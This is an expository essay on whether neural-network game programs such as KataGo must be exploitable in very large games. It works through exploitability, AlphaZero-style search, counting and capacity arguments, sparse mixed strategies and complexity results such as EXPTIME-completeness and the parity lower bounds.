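# Whether finite neural networks must always be exploitable in very large games

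## What exploitability means and what the claim says

A player in a two-player game is exploitable if some opponent can hold it to a worse result than perfect play would guarantee. Programs built around neural networks play chess and Go far better than any person, but some of them lose to weak opponents trained only to find their mistakes. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) reports that one such opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program.

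The common argument that no repair to a network can ever be complete conflates several claims of very different strength. The argument is that a network has a finite number of adjustable parameters, while Go has more possible positions than the universe has atoms, so some weakness must remain. Telling those claims apart requires a few definitions from game theory.

### Values, best responses and exploitability

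The games considered here have two players and are zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If every game must end after finitely many moves, all possible games form a tree whose root is the starting position, whose branches are legal moves and whose leaves are finished games. A policy is a rule that gives a move, or probabilities over moves, for every position a player may face. Chess, Go and Connect Four are also games of perfect information, meaning that each player always knows everything that has happened in the game so far. Poker is not a game of perfect information, because players cannot see each other's cards.

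The value of the game is the result each side can guarantee from the starting position with perfect play. In a perfect-information game, one finds it by working backwards from the final positions. A position is worth as much to the first player as the best position one move later if it is the first player's turn, and as much as the worst if it is the opponent's. Repeating this back to the starting position gives a win for the first player in Connect Four and, according to *Othello is Solved* (2023), a draw in Othello.

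Where players move at the same moment or hide information, they may need to randomise, and the definition has to deal in averages. Write u(π, σ) for the average result of a player who follows policy π against an opponent who follows policy σ. The value V of the game is then

V = max over π ( min over σ u(π, σ) ) = min over σ ( max over π u(π, σ) )

The two expressions agree, so it makes no difference which side has to reveal its policy first. The best response to π is the policy σ that makes u(π, σ) as small as possible, and the exploitability of π is the distance between the value of the game and what π gets against that opponent:

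exploitability of π = V − min over σ u(π, σ)

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the value is 0, because a player who picks each sign a third of the time averages 0 against any opponent. Consider a player who instead chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays rock beats the scissors and loses to the paper, for an average of 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. Always playing scissors averages 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4, and always playing paper averages 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. No mixture of the three signs can do better than the best of them, so always playing paper is a best response. The rock-heavy player averages −1/4 against it and therefore has an exploitability of 0 − (−1/4) = 1/4. The opponent who always plays paper has an exploitability of 1, because anyone who always plays scissors beats it every round. Since the best response to one player can lose badly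 to others, an adversarial policy, meaning an opponent trained to beat one particular agent (the victim), need not play well in general.

Definitions in the literature differ by a factor of two at most. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) uses the one above, for a single player's strategy. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) takes a pair of strategies and averages over the two players, while *Easy as ABCs* (2024) adds them up. Two rock-heavy players facing each other would score 1/4 with averaging and 1/2 with adding. Zero exploitability means the same thing under all three definitions.

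### How AlphaZero-style programs choose a move

KataGo and its relatives follow the design of AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). The neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and a single number estimating the final result. It is a function approximator, meaning a model with a fixed number of adjustable parameters that gives estimates even for positions it has never seen. Before each move, the program runs a tree search. It traces many lines of play from the current position, favoring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has rarely tried, and uses the network's estimate at the end of each line to update the values of the moves that led there. Each of these steps is called a visit, and the number of visits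 measures how much the program searches. The program then plays the move with the most visits or picks a move at random with probability proportional to its visits. In training, the agent plays games against copies of itself, which is called self-play. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to bring the estimated results closer to the actual ones and the move probabilities closer to the proportions that the search produced. The search usually chooses better moves than the network would alone, so training on its results tends to improve the network, which in turn improves the search. Starting from random play, AlphaZero surpassed human level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours of training.

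An opponent faces a policy made up of the network and the search together, so changing the number of visits changes the policy even when the network stays the same. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* that this kind of search excels in deterministic games of perfect information but cannot minimise exploitability in games like poker. An exploitable weakness would therefore be expected in a poker program of this type, but it is more interesting in Go, where a perfect policy exists that needs no randomness.

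### Which mistakes an opponent can use

In a game without chance or hidden information, a deterministic program always plays the same move in the same position. A best response to it never needs to randomise, and without randomness on either side only one game can result. The program's worst result is therefore a win, a draw or a loss. Its exploitability is the number of steps by which that result falls short of the value of the game, where a step is the difference between a win and a draw or between a draw and a loss, so it must be 0, 1 or 2. In Othello, where perfect play leads to a draw, a deterministic program that can be beaten at all will lose every game to an opponent who knows the winning moves.

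One mistake is enough for a program to lose. When a program loses a game of Othello, the value of the position from its side starts at 0 and ends at −1. The opponent's moves cannot lower this value, because it already assumes the opponent's best play. They can only leave it unchanged or, if the opponent blunders, raise it. So one of the program's own moves must have turned a position worth at least a draw into a lost one, and from that point perfect play by the opponent wins.

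Many mistakes never matter in this way. If the program's own earlier moves rule a position out, no opponent can bring it about, and a blunder there costs nothing. A blunder that merely hands back a gift is free as well: when the opponent stumbles into a lost position and the program lets it escape with a draw, the program has still secured the value of the game. (A program that varies its moves can land between the steps. If its only error turns a draw into a loss, and it makes that error one time in ten in a position the opponent can force, its exploitability is 0.1.)

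A position is reachable under a given policy if it can arise when one player follows that policy and the opponent plays any legal moves. In a large game, only a small minority of positions are reachable. A game tree with w moves at each turn and d turns in all contains w^d lines of play, but a fixed policy allows only one move at each of the player's own turns, which leaves about w^(d/2) lines, the square root of the total. In an example from *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), with ten moves at each of six turns, a million lines shrink to a thousand. In a very large game, the number of remaining lines can still be astronomical. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly solved*, counted the Connect Four positions that can occur when at least one side follows a fixed optimal policy, and found about 342 million out of the 4.53 trillion that the rules allow. A player who knew the right moves in those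 positions could play at random in the other 99.99% without doing any worse.

Researchers who solve games have terms for this difference. A game is weakly solved when they know its value and a strategy that secures that value from the starting position, as they do for checkers and Othello. It is strongly solved when they know the outcome of every position that can arise, which lets a program play perfectly even after mistakes on both sides, as *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) points out. A weak solution gives a policy with zero exploitability, but that policy may fail to take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. Takizawa introduced the term "semi-strongly solved" for a solution that does take advantage of them but doesn't cover positions where both sides have already made mistakes.

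It is easy to confuse being unexploitable with a stricter standard, perfect play. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) defines perfect play as an optimal move from every legal position, and distinguishes it from superhuman play, which beats people or strong programs. Perfect play is a sensible target for a study of what a network has learned, but a program could choose the wrong move in trillions of positions and still be impossible to exploit.

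### Four claims under one sentence

"Neural networks are always exploitable" can mean at least four things, in rising order of strength:

1. The existence claim: in some legal position, the program chooses a move that makes its prospects worse.
2. The forcing claim: some opponent, starting from the normal starting position, can hold the program to less than the value of the game. Its exploitability is above zero.
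3. The cost claim: an attacker can find such an opponent at an affordable price.
4. The persistence claim: however large the network grows, an attacker can still find a winning opponent at an affordable price.

The Connect Four count shows how wide the gap between existence and forcing can be. Even when an attacker can force a win, finding it may take too much computation, because computing an exact best response requires searching the whole game tree. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) call this barely feasible for a form of poker with about 10^14 decision points, and it is infeasible for Go, which has about 10^170. They also observe that exploitability alone is not very informative, because a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. The two programs differ in how much work an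 attacker has to do to beat them.

In practice, attackers can freeze the program's policy, which turns the game into a one-player problem with the program as part of the environment. They can then train an opponent against it with ordinary learning methods. The opponent's results give a lower bound on the program's exploitability but not an upper bound, since a better attacker might exploit it further. Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo must have weaknesses because optimal play is intractable in a game as complex as Go. It was less clear whether anyone could find them, because self-play tends to expose the easy exploits and train the program to resist them.

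The definition of robustness in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) includes a requirement that training an opponent to defeat the program should take a large amount of computing. Defeating it with little computing would not be enough to show a specific weakness, because someone might have found a more efficient way to train a better Go player. Wang and colleagues therefore look for a cycle in which the attacker beats the victim, the victim beats a third player, and the third player beats the attacker. Such a cycle suggests that the attacker is winning through a specific weakness in the victim rather than greater overall skill.

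The persistence claim is ambiguous in two further ways. "Affordable" could mean within a fixed budget or within a fixed share of the victim's training budget. Making the network larger might eventually protect it from an attacker with a fixed budget, but never from one whose budget grows with the victim's. "However large the network" could refer only to networks that present training methods produce, or to every possible network. A proof of the broader version would have to cover even a network whose parameters came from a perfect solver, a program that returns the exact value of any position in a solved game.

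### What "always" can mean

That broader version of the persistence claim is false for any single finite game. A finite game has finitely many positions, so a large enough table can list the outcome of every one, and a program that looks one move ahead in the table plays perfectly. A large enough neural network can reproduce the table, for instance with one internal unit for each position. Böck built such a table for Connect Four (*Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, 2025). It records win, draw or loss for every position, occupies 89.6 gigabytes and took 47 hours to compute on a single processor core with 128 gigabytes of memory. That is roughly a sixth of a bit per position, so a complete solution can be much smaller than a plain list of the game's positions.

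Nobody will store 10^170 separate entries for Go, but that limit is physical, so "always" becomes a claim about every size of network that people could actually build. The other defensible reading is that, in a family of ever larger games such as Go on n × n boards, networks that grow at some stated rate must eventually become exploitable. The number of positions can rise quickly as a board grows. By Böck's counts, adding one row to Connect Four raises it from 4.53 trillion to about 162 trillion, some 36 times as many. A claim about a family of games can be a theorem, but such a theorem need not imply anything about the ordinary 19 × 19 board.

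### The three arguments

The argument from size is that a network with a fixed number of parameters can express only a limited range of policies, while the number of positions grows exponentially with the size of the board. The network must therefore get some positions wrong, and an opponent can steer the game toward them.

The argument from coverage is about training. Self-play programs learn mostly from positions in their own games, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that facing only an identical opponent may discourage exploration. Coverage, meaning how well the training data represent the positions an opponent could bring about, is then poor away from the program's usual play. An opponent can steer the game into those positions, where the network has little relevant training.

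In the geometric argument, each board position is a point in a space of hundreds of dimensions. Many high-dimensional spaces have a property called concentration of measure, which means that almost every point lies close to any set that is not tiny. If the positions a network misjudges form such a set, almost every position has a misjudged one nearby, and an opponent should be able to reach it with a small detour.

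## Counting arguments about network size and game size

The argument from size has two versions. One compares the number of policies a network can express with the number a game allows. The other counts the lines of play open to an opponent and concludes that the network must make a mistake in some of them. The arithmetic is right in both, but concluding that a program is exploitable also requires a much weaker assumption, either about which policies are good or about how mistakes are distributed.

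### More policies than settings of the weights

A network with 30 million adjustable parameters, or weights, of 16 bits each stores 4.8 × 10^8 bits. The weights therefore have 2^(4.8 × 10^8) possible settings, so the network can express at most that many functions. Adding a tree search does not raise this limit, because the weights still determine every move when the number of visits and the random seed are fixed.

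If only a quarter of the 4.53 trillion Connect Four positions in Böck's count offer a choice of moves, there are at least 2^(1.1 × 10^12) deterministic policies. That exponent is more than 2,000 times the network's, and a network able to express all these policies would need at least 70 billion weights. In Go, each of the 361 points can be empty, black or white, and about 1.2% of the resulting arrangements are legal. That leaves roughly 2 × 10^170 positions, so the exponent in the number of Go policies would have about 170 digits.

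By the pigeonhole principle, the network can represent almost none of the possible policies for Connect Four or Go. But almost every policy is also terrible, since its move in each position is arbitrary. The counting argument doesn't identify which policies the network can't represent, so one can conclude that the network is exploitable only by assuming that these include every unexploitable policy.

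The count does not support that assumption. In any finite game, perfect play can be described briefly by the rules and an instruction to search every continuation to the end and work backwards. A programmer could write this for Go in a few kilobytes of code. There are far fewer programs of that size than settings of 30 million weights, so by the pigeonhole argument they can represent an even smaller share of the possible policies, yet one of them plays perfectly. It would never finish computing its first move, but the number of policies does not measure how long a policy takes to compute.

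### A vast game with a tiny strategy

Exhaustive search is too slow to use in very large games, but some games have perfect strategies that are both fast and much smaller than the game itself. Nim is one example. Two players take turns removing one or more objects from any one heap, and whoever takes the last remaining object wins.

The perfect strategy, which mathematicians have had since 1901, relies on an operation called exclusive-or. Write the heap sizes in binary, one under the other, and put a 1 below every column that contains an odd number of 1s and a 0 below the rest. If the result is zero, the player to move is lost against perfect play. Otherwise that player can win. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

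```
3             011
4             100
5             101
exclusive-or  010
```

The result is not zero, so the player to move can win. The winning move changes a heap that has a 1 in the column of the result's leading 1, and only the heap of 3 does. Its new size is the exclusive-or of its old size and the result. Since 011 and 010 give 001, the player reduces the heap from 3 to 1, and the heaps of 1, 4 and 5 now give zero. Any move by the opponent changes exactly one heap, and therefore at least one column, so the result is no longer zero and the first player can make it zero again. For instance, if the opponent removes the whole heap of 5, the remaining 1 and 4 give 101, and the first player gets back to zero by reducing the 4 to 1. An empty table also gives zero, so the opponent will be the one to face it.

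Nim with 100 heaps of up to 1,023 objects has 2^1000 positions, about 10^301, which is far more than Go has. The rule still fits in a few lines of code and runs almost instantly. The size of a game therefore sets no lower limit on the size of a fast, perfect strategy. Experiments on Nim have tested the separate question of whether a network would learn the rule from self-play. Nim is unusually simple in structure, however, and nobody has a comparable rule for Go. There may not be one.

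Games without a known rule still contain much regularity. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) describes a database with the exact result of every checkers position with ten pieces or fewer. It stores 39 trillion positions in 237 gigabytes, or 154 positions per byte. Böck's program counted Connect Four positions using a data structure that merges repeated patterns. On boards five columns wide, going from five rows to nine multiplied the number of positions by about 33,000 but the number of nodes in the structure by only about 160. The structure records which positions can occur, not who wins them, so it is weaker evidence than the checkers database. Both show that the number of positions can greatly overstate the amount of information in a game.

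One version of the capacity argument does hold, and it starts from the size of the smallest circuit, or network of logic gates, that judges every position correctly. Lipton and Young's *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* considers any yes-or-no question about strings of n bits, such as whether a given position is a win. Let C be the size of the smallest circuit that always answers correctly. For n above some threshold, and for any size s up to C/(27n), there is a list of 9s strings on which every circuit of size s gets at least a sixth of the answers wrong. The theorem also covers neural networks with weights of limited precision, since they can be rewritten as circuits. If a network is much too small to judge every position correctly, then every network of that size misjudges many positions on the same fairly short list.

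The theorem depends on C, which nobody knows for Go. In Nim, C is tiny, so the theorem doesn't apply to any network of reasonable size. The theorem is also about how a program judges positions, and a program that misjudges a position can still choose the right move in it, or may never face it.

### If errors fell independently

The second version of the argument is about the opponent's options. Suppose that a game lasts for 75 moves by each side and that the opponent always has 10 moves available. Against a deterministic program there are then 10^75 lines of play, and the program has to choose a move in about 1.1 × 10^75 situations. Suppose also that it has the same small chance p of a fatal error in each situation, independently of the others. If p were one in 10^70, which is far too small to measure, the program would still make about 110,000 fatal errors across all lines of play. The chance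 of its making none would be about e^(−110,000). To have a decent chance of making none, it would need an error rate below about one in 10^75. Different move orders often lead to the same position, so the true number of situations is smaller, but in a game like Go it would still be enormous.

Even if this argument is correct, it supports only the claim that a losing line exists. An opponent playing at random would meet a fatal error in at most one of every 1/(75p) games, or about one in 10^68 for p = 10^(−70). If the errors are independent, an attacker also has no pattern to use in finding them.

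The pigeonhole count also shows that the independence assumption is false. A program's weights and the rules of the game fully determine where it errs. The weights take 4.8 × 10^8 bits and the rules a few thousand more, so the complete list of errors can be described in about that many bits. Describing independent errors at a rate of one in a thousand over 10^75 situations would take about 10^73 bits. No network of realistic size can therefore make independent errors across all these situations. It has to apply the same few computations to every position, and a learned rule is right or wrong on whole classes of positions.

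For example, suppose a program plays 100-heap Nim by the exclusive-or rule but ignores the highest of the ten binary digits of each heap size. It makes no mistakes in the 2^900 positions where every heap is smaller than 512, but it almost always throws away a win when an odd number of heaps have 512 or more objects. Multiplying an average error rate by the number of lines of play would give a badly wrong estimate in both regions.

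If a program's errors are correlated across positions, it can play flawlessly over astronomically many lines, which independent errors would rule out. This weakens the argument that a losing line must exist. But any flaw the program does have will appear in a huge number of positions, so an attacker can find it more easily and exploit it repeatedly.

The Othello solution hints at such errors in practice. It relied on Edax, a strong Othello program whose hand-designed search uses a function that estimates the value of a position. Edax took surprisingly long to settle some positions that looked clearly won or lost. *Othello is Solved* suggests this may be because the function makes large, systematic errors, especially in positions unlikely to arise in real games.

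Correlation between errors also matters for tree search. Schaeffer and colleagues considered whether their result for checkers would change if their computation had the wrong value for one position 40 moves from the start, counting both sides' moves. They judged the chance vanishingly small, because the error would have to make a difference at every one of the 40 steps back to the starting position. Search in a playing program filters out isolated errors in much the same way. It is much less effective against an error that affects every position it searches, because the alternatives it compares are then all wrong together.

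### The positions that a policy has to answer

A fixed policy can reach only about the square root of the number of lines in the full game tree. In a game of 40 turns with 10 moves available at each, that is 10^20 lines out of 10^40. The figure of 10^75 lines in the independent-errors argument already reflects this reduction from the 10^150 lines in the full tree.

The pigeonhole count does not include it, and the difference is large. Takizawa's count of reachable Connect Four positions, about 342 million, treats mirror images as separate and includes finished games, so it overstates the number of decisions. Even so, naming one of seven columns for each position takes only 9.6 × 10^8 bits, which would fit into 60 million 16-bit weights. The requirement drops from at least 70 billion weights to at most 60 million, even if the moves follow no pattern, though this does not count the work of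 looking up a position.

Proofs that solve a game rely on the same saving. To show that one side can secure a draw, a search needs to examine only one good move for that side in each position, but every reply by the opponent. The standard algorithm, alpha-beta search, skips lines that cannot affect the outcome. As Schaeffer and colleagues explain, it gets the full square-root saving only if it tries the right move first every time.

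Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that perfect play leads to a draw. They worked backwards from the end of the game to build a database of positions with up to ten pieces. Working forwards from the start, a program managing the proof picked out the positions that still mattered and passed them to solvers, which tried to connect them to the database. There are roughly 300 ways to play the first three moves, and solving 19 of them was enough to settle the game, because the rest were duplicates or could not change the result. The stored part of the proof contains about 10^7 positions, each backed by a search of about 10^7 more, for a total near 10^14. The computation began in 1989 and ran almost continuously, apart from a break of several years.

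For Othello, which has about 10^28 positions, the solution began with the 2,958,551 positions that have 50 empty squares and at least one legal move, counting symmetrical positions as identical. The program Edax evaluated all of them, and a selection procedure then found 2,587 whose predicted results, if correct, would together prove the game a draw. Confirming these predictions required solving 1,505,367,525 positions with 36 empty squares exactly and searching about 1.5 × 10^18 positions in total. With enough search, an imperfect evaluator had predicted all 2,587 results correctly, although some of its estimates further down the tree needed correcting.

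Solving checkers required examining about one in 5 million of its positions, and solving Othello about one in 7 billion. Both searches were thousands of times larger than the square root of the number of positions, because the best moves were not known in advance. In Go, even the square root is about 10^85, so a program cannot store an answer for each position it might face and must generalise.

Both solutions combine stored results with search. Writing out the whole checkers proof would have taken many tens of terabytes, so the researchers stored only the top of it. When a game goes past the stored part, the program computes the rest in roughly two minutes per search. The perfect Othello player uses a table while more than 36 squares are empty, then switches to searching with Edax. The memory a perfect strategy needs depends on how much computing time it is allowed, which is another reason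 why counting positions cannot determine how large a network must be.

### Small mixtures for games with hidden information

The counting problem takes another form in games like poker, where a good player may have to randomise. A pure strategy is a deterministic policy, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. Lipton and Young point out that the optimal mixed strategy in an exponentially large game is generally too large to write down, but they prove that a nearly optimal one can be much smaller.

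Let payoffs run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, and let V be the value of the game. Suppose that the opponent has c pure strategies and choose a margin ε. If

k ≥ ln(c) / (2ε²)

then there is a list of k pure strategies, possibly with repeats, such that a player who picks from it with equal probabilities averages at least V − ε against every opponent.

The proof starts by drawing k pure strategies at random from the optimal mix. Against any one opposing strategy, the expected average of their results is at least V. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the actual average falls short of V by ε or more is at most e^(−2kε²), which is less than 1/c when k is above the stated limit. Across all c opposing strategies, the expected number against which the average falls that far short is therefore less than 1. Since this number is always whole, it must be 0 for at least one possible draw,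 and that draw is the list.

Suppose the opponents are all those that a given type of network with 10 million 16-bit weights can express. There are at most 2^(1.6 × 10^8) of them, so ln(c) is about 1.1 × 10^8. With ε = 0.05, 2ε² is 0.005 and k is about 2.2 × 10^10. A player who picks at random from a list of about 22 billion pure strategies can therefore hold every such opponent's chance of winning to within five percentage points of the value, whatever the size of the game. Opponents who randomise among these networks do no better. Picking from the list takes only 35 coin flips per game. The length of the list is proportional to the number of weights in the opponent's network.

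The theorem doesn't fully answer the argument from size, because it doesn't limit how large each strategy on the list can be. A pure strategy is a plan for the entire game and may have no short description. If each plan on the list could be played by a network with 30 million weights, storing all the networks would take about 1.3 × 10^18 bytes, which is large but physically possible. However, the theorem gives no reason to think that networks of that size could play these plans. Its proof also draws the strategies from the optimal mix, which nobody has for a very large game, so it shows that a good list exists but not how to find one.

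The limit on the opponent's size is also essential. If the opponent can use any policy, ln(c) grows roughly with the number of positions, and k would have more than 170 digits in a hidden-information game as large as Go.

### How many strategies an optimal mix contains

The support of a mixed strategy is the set of pure strategies that it plays with positive probability. How large it must be depends on how much the players can hide from each other. With perfect information, as in Go, a single pure strategy is enough (Schmid, Moravcik and Hladik, 2014, *Bounding the Support Size in Extensive Form Games with Imperfect Information*). For card games, Schmid, Moravcik and Hladik bound a related quantity, the number of actions that a player must mix at any one decision. In two-player Texas hold'em this is at most 2,652, twice the number of possible two-card hands, even under the betting rules of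 a 2014 computer competition, which allowed up to 20,000 actions. Before the first shared cards appear, the bound is 338. The proof shifts probability from some bets to others without changing any player's expected payoff. This requirement gives a system of linear equations, about one for each hand a player might hold, which always has a solution that uses no more bets than there are equations.

In games with random payoffs, by contrast, an optimal mix typically uses about half of a player's pure strategies. Cosson and Massoulié (2026), in *The value of random zero-sum games*, trace this to experiments from the 1980s on games with n pure strategies for each player and independent random payoffs. The, experiments suggested that the size of the support, the set of strategies the mix uses, is distributed like the number of heads in n coin tosses. A later proof showed that the size is between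 0.1n and 0.9n with high probability. Brandl (2016), in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, found the exact distribution for symmetric games, such as rock-paper-scissors. Under mild conditions on the randomness, each set with an odd number of strategies has probability 2^(−(n−1)) of being the support, and each set with an even number has probability zero.

Exact optimal play in a random game requires mixing over a number of strategies that grows in proportion to the total, but near-optimal play need not be complicated. Cosson and Massoulié use the observation that a player can choose among all n strategies with equal probability. In a game with a million strategies a side and payoffs that typically differ from zero by about 1, the best reply to this policy gains only about 0.005. The policy has the largest possible support but can be described in one line,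 so the size of the support is a poor guide to how much a network would have to store.

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) prove that for any table of wins and losses among 2^1000 strategies, Go contains strategies with exactly those results. In their construction, each player uses the opening moves to signal which strategy they are following. By placing stones on one half of the board, each can transmit at least 1,000 bits while both a win and a loss are still possible. The two then play out the result in the table, with one losing on purpose if necessary. The table can be a cycle in which every strategy beats the previous one and the first beats the last. It can also be random, in which case Brandl's theorem implies that the best mix within the set would usually contain about half of the 2^1000 strategies.

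None of this means that a good Go player has to mix strategies, and strategies that follow such a code are weak. Czarnecki and colleagues conjecture that cycles become rarer as play approaches perfection, and found that pattern in samples of strategies from nine games.

Supports in such samples are small. In *Online Double Oracle*, Dinh, Yang and colleagues (2021) computed optimal mixes for payoff tables compiled by Czarnecki and colleagues. The mix used 3 of 888 strategies for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, 13 of 1,933 for Go on a 3 × 3 board, 23 of 1,470 for Connect Four and 1 of 880 for tic-tac-toe. These tables hold only a tiny fraction of each game's strategies, so they cannot establish how large the support is in the full game. In full Connect Four the support is 1, so the mix of 23 probably means that none of the 1,470 sampled strategies was perfect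 and that several were needed to offset one another's mistakes.

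## Computational limits on perfect play and on finding exploits

Exhaustive search would play Go perfectly, but it would take too long to choose even the first move. Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, and for some board games it rules out any fast method of perfect play. These theorems apply to games whose boards can be arbitrarily large, so they do not settle the question for a board of fixed size. Similar reasoning suggests that an attacker looking for an exploit can also face a search too long to finish.

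### Perfect play on growing boards

Complexity theorists generalise chess, checkers and Go to n × n boards and ask which side wins from a given position. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes at most some fixed power of the input's size in steps, such as its cube. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that such algorithms can answer. The larger class EXPTIME allows 2^p(n) steps for any polynomial p. All three games are in EXPTIME because a computer can list the exponentially many positions and work backwards from the finished ones.

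Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess is EXPTIME-complete. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983 and for checkers in 1984. A problem in EXPTIME is complete if every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. For Go, this means any yes-or-no question a computer can answer in exponential time can be turned into a position on a large enough board that Black wins exactly when the answer is yes.

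This is an obstacle because EXPTIME and P are different classes, as the time hierarchy theorem of 1965 shows. The proof uses a program D that reads the text of another program, runs that program with the text as its input for up to 2^n steps, where n is the length of the text, and then gives the opposite answer. D takes exponential time. If some polynomial-time program Q always agreed with D, adding enough comments to Q's text would make 2^n larger than the number of steps Q takes on it, so D would run Q to the end and reverse its answer. Q and D would then disagree, so no such Q exists. D's question can be turned into a Go position, so a polynomial-time program that judged Go positions would provide such a Q. This proves, without any unproved assumption, that no polynomial-time program can judge Go positions.

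The argument extends to programs that only choose moves. For every yes-or-no question in EXPTIME, the question with the answers reversed is also in EXPTIME. One can therefore construct a position where the player to move must choose between two lines of play, one that wins if the answer is yes and one that wins if it is no, so a perfect player's choice reveals the answer. The argument also extends to training. If a training procedure with a fixed random seed could produce a perfect player for every n in polynomial time, the procedure and the player together would be a polynomial-time algorithm for perfect play.

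The result requires rules that allow games to last for exponentially many moves. Robson's proof uses Go's basic ko rule, which stops a player from immediately retaking a single stone to restore the previous position, but allows longer cycles. The proof does not cover superko, a rule often used in computer Go that forbids any earlier board position from recurring. An earlier proof by Lichtenstein and Michael Sipser does not involve ko, but it shows only that Go is at least as hard as everything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Othello on an n × n board is PSPACE-complete, since every move fills a square and the game soon ends. The time hierarchy theorem does not separate PSPACE from P, so ruling out fast perfect play in Othello, or in Go with superko, requires assuming that the two classes differ.

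### Why a program might still be unexploitable

For n × n Go under the basic ko rule, the theorem implies that computing perfect play takes more than 2^(n^c) steps on infinitely many board sizes, for some constant c > 0. But 19 need not be one of those sizes, and a lookup table of answers exists for any single board size.

The theorem is also about the hardest positions that the rules allow, which a good policy may never have to face. One example is Node Kayles, a game in which players take turns choosing a point in a diagram of points and lines. Each choice removes that point and all its neighbours, and whoever moves last wins. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, note that Node Kayles is PSPACE-complete. But if the game starts with two identical copies of a complicated diagram, the second player can win by answering every move with the same move in the other copy. This reply is always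 available, so the second player moves last.

This policy requires almost no computation and has zero exploitability. It would be useless in a position where one copy is empty and the other untouched, which can be as hard to judge as any position in the game. But a second player who always copies never faces such a position.

EXPTIME-completeness therefore supports the existence claim for fast programs on large boards, but not the forcing claim. Each board size has only one normal starting position, and the theorem does not show that solving the game from that position is hard.

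Another gap is that a polynomial-time algorithm is a single program for all board sizes, whereas someone could use a different network for each size, with weights that took an astronomical amount of computation to find. This corresponds to the class P/poly, which contains every problem that has, for each input length, a polynomial-size circuit that gives all the right answers, even if nobody has a quick way to find that circuit. EXPTIME-completeness rules out perfect networks of polynomial size only if EXPTIME is not contained in P/poly.

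Most complexity theorists expect that EXPTIME is not contained in P/poly, but no one has proved it. Albert Meyer showed, in a theorem that Richard Karp and Richard Lipton published in 1980, that EXPTIME can be contained in P/poly only if P and NP differ, meaning that some problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time cannot be solved in polynomial time. A proof that small networks suffice would therefore settle P versus NP. That problem was still open on December 3, 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote about it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

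The opposite result, that some EXPTIME problems need circuits larger than any polynomial, would not settle P versus NP. It was probably also unproved in late 2026, since Fortnow called a different result the year's most important in complexity so far in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (November 24, 2026). That result is an analogue of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply numbers. The closest known theorem may be from 2024, when Chen, Hirahara and Ren proved that a somewhat larger class than EXPTIME contains problems requiring circuits of nearly the maximum possible size.

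### Shallow circuits and parity

Much stronger limits apply to circuits with few layers. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. In Nim, the player to move loses against perfect play when the heap sizes, written in binary and stacked, have parity 0 in every column, so judging a position means computing parities.

A two-layer circuit can compute the parity of n bits using AND gates that read the bits or their negations and a single OR gate that combines the results. Each AND gate that can output 1 must read every bit, because if it ignored one, flipping that bit would change the parity but not the gate's output. Each AND gate therefore outputs 1 for at most one string, so the circuit needs one for each of the 2^(n−1) strings with odd parity. For one binary column of a Nim position with 100 heaps, that is about 6 × 10^29 gates. A tree of two-input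 XOR gates computes the same parity with only 99 gates, in seven layers.

More layers help, but a circuit with polynomially many gates still cannot compute parity if the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows. The proof works by setting most of the inputs to 0 or 1 at random. An AND gate with many inputs will almost certainly receive a 0, which fixes its output, and an OR gate with many inputs will almost certainly receive a 1. The remaining gates depend on so few inputs that two neighbouring layers can be rewritten and merged. Repeating this removes the layers one at a time, until the output depends on only a few of the inputs left free. Parity still depends on all of them, so the circuit cannot compute it. In Johan Håstad's version of the theorem, a circuit with d layers needs at least 2^(c·n^(1/(d−1))) gates to compute the parity of n inputs, where c is a positive constant that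 may depend on d. Parity is therefore outside AC⁰, the class of problems that constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can solve.

*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) applies this theorem to a restricted kind of neural network. Its inputs and unit outputs are all 0 or 1. The number of layers is fixed, the number of units is polynomial, and the weights are never negative, although a unit may read the negation of an input. Weights and thresholds are multiples of a fixed step and cannot exceed a fixed maximum, however large the board.

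For instance, if the weights come in steps of 1/4 and no threshold is above 2, then whenever a unit switches on, at most eight of its active inputs are enough to switch it on. An OR of polynomially many ANDs, each reading at most eight inputs, can therefore replace the unit. Replacing every unit this way turns the network into an AC⁰ circuit, so no family of such networks can play Nim perfectly from every position on every board size if it sees only the current position.

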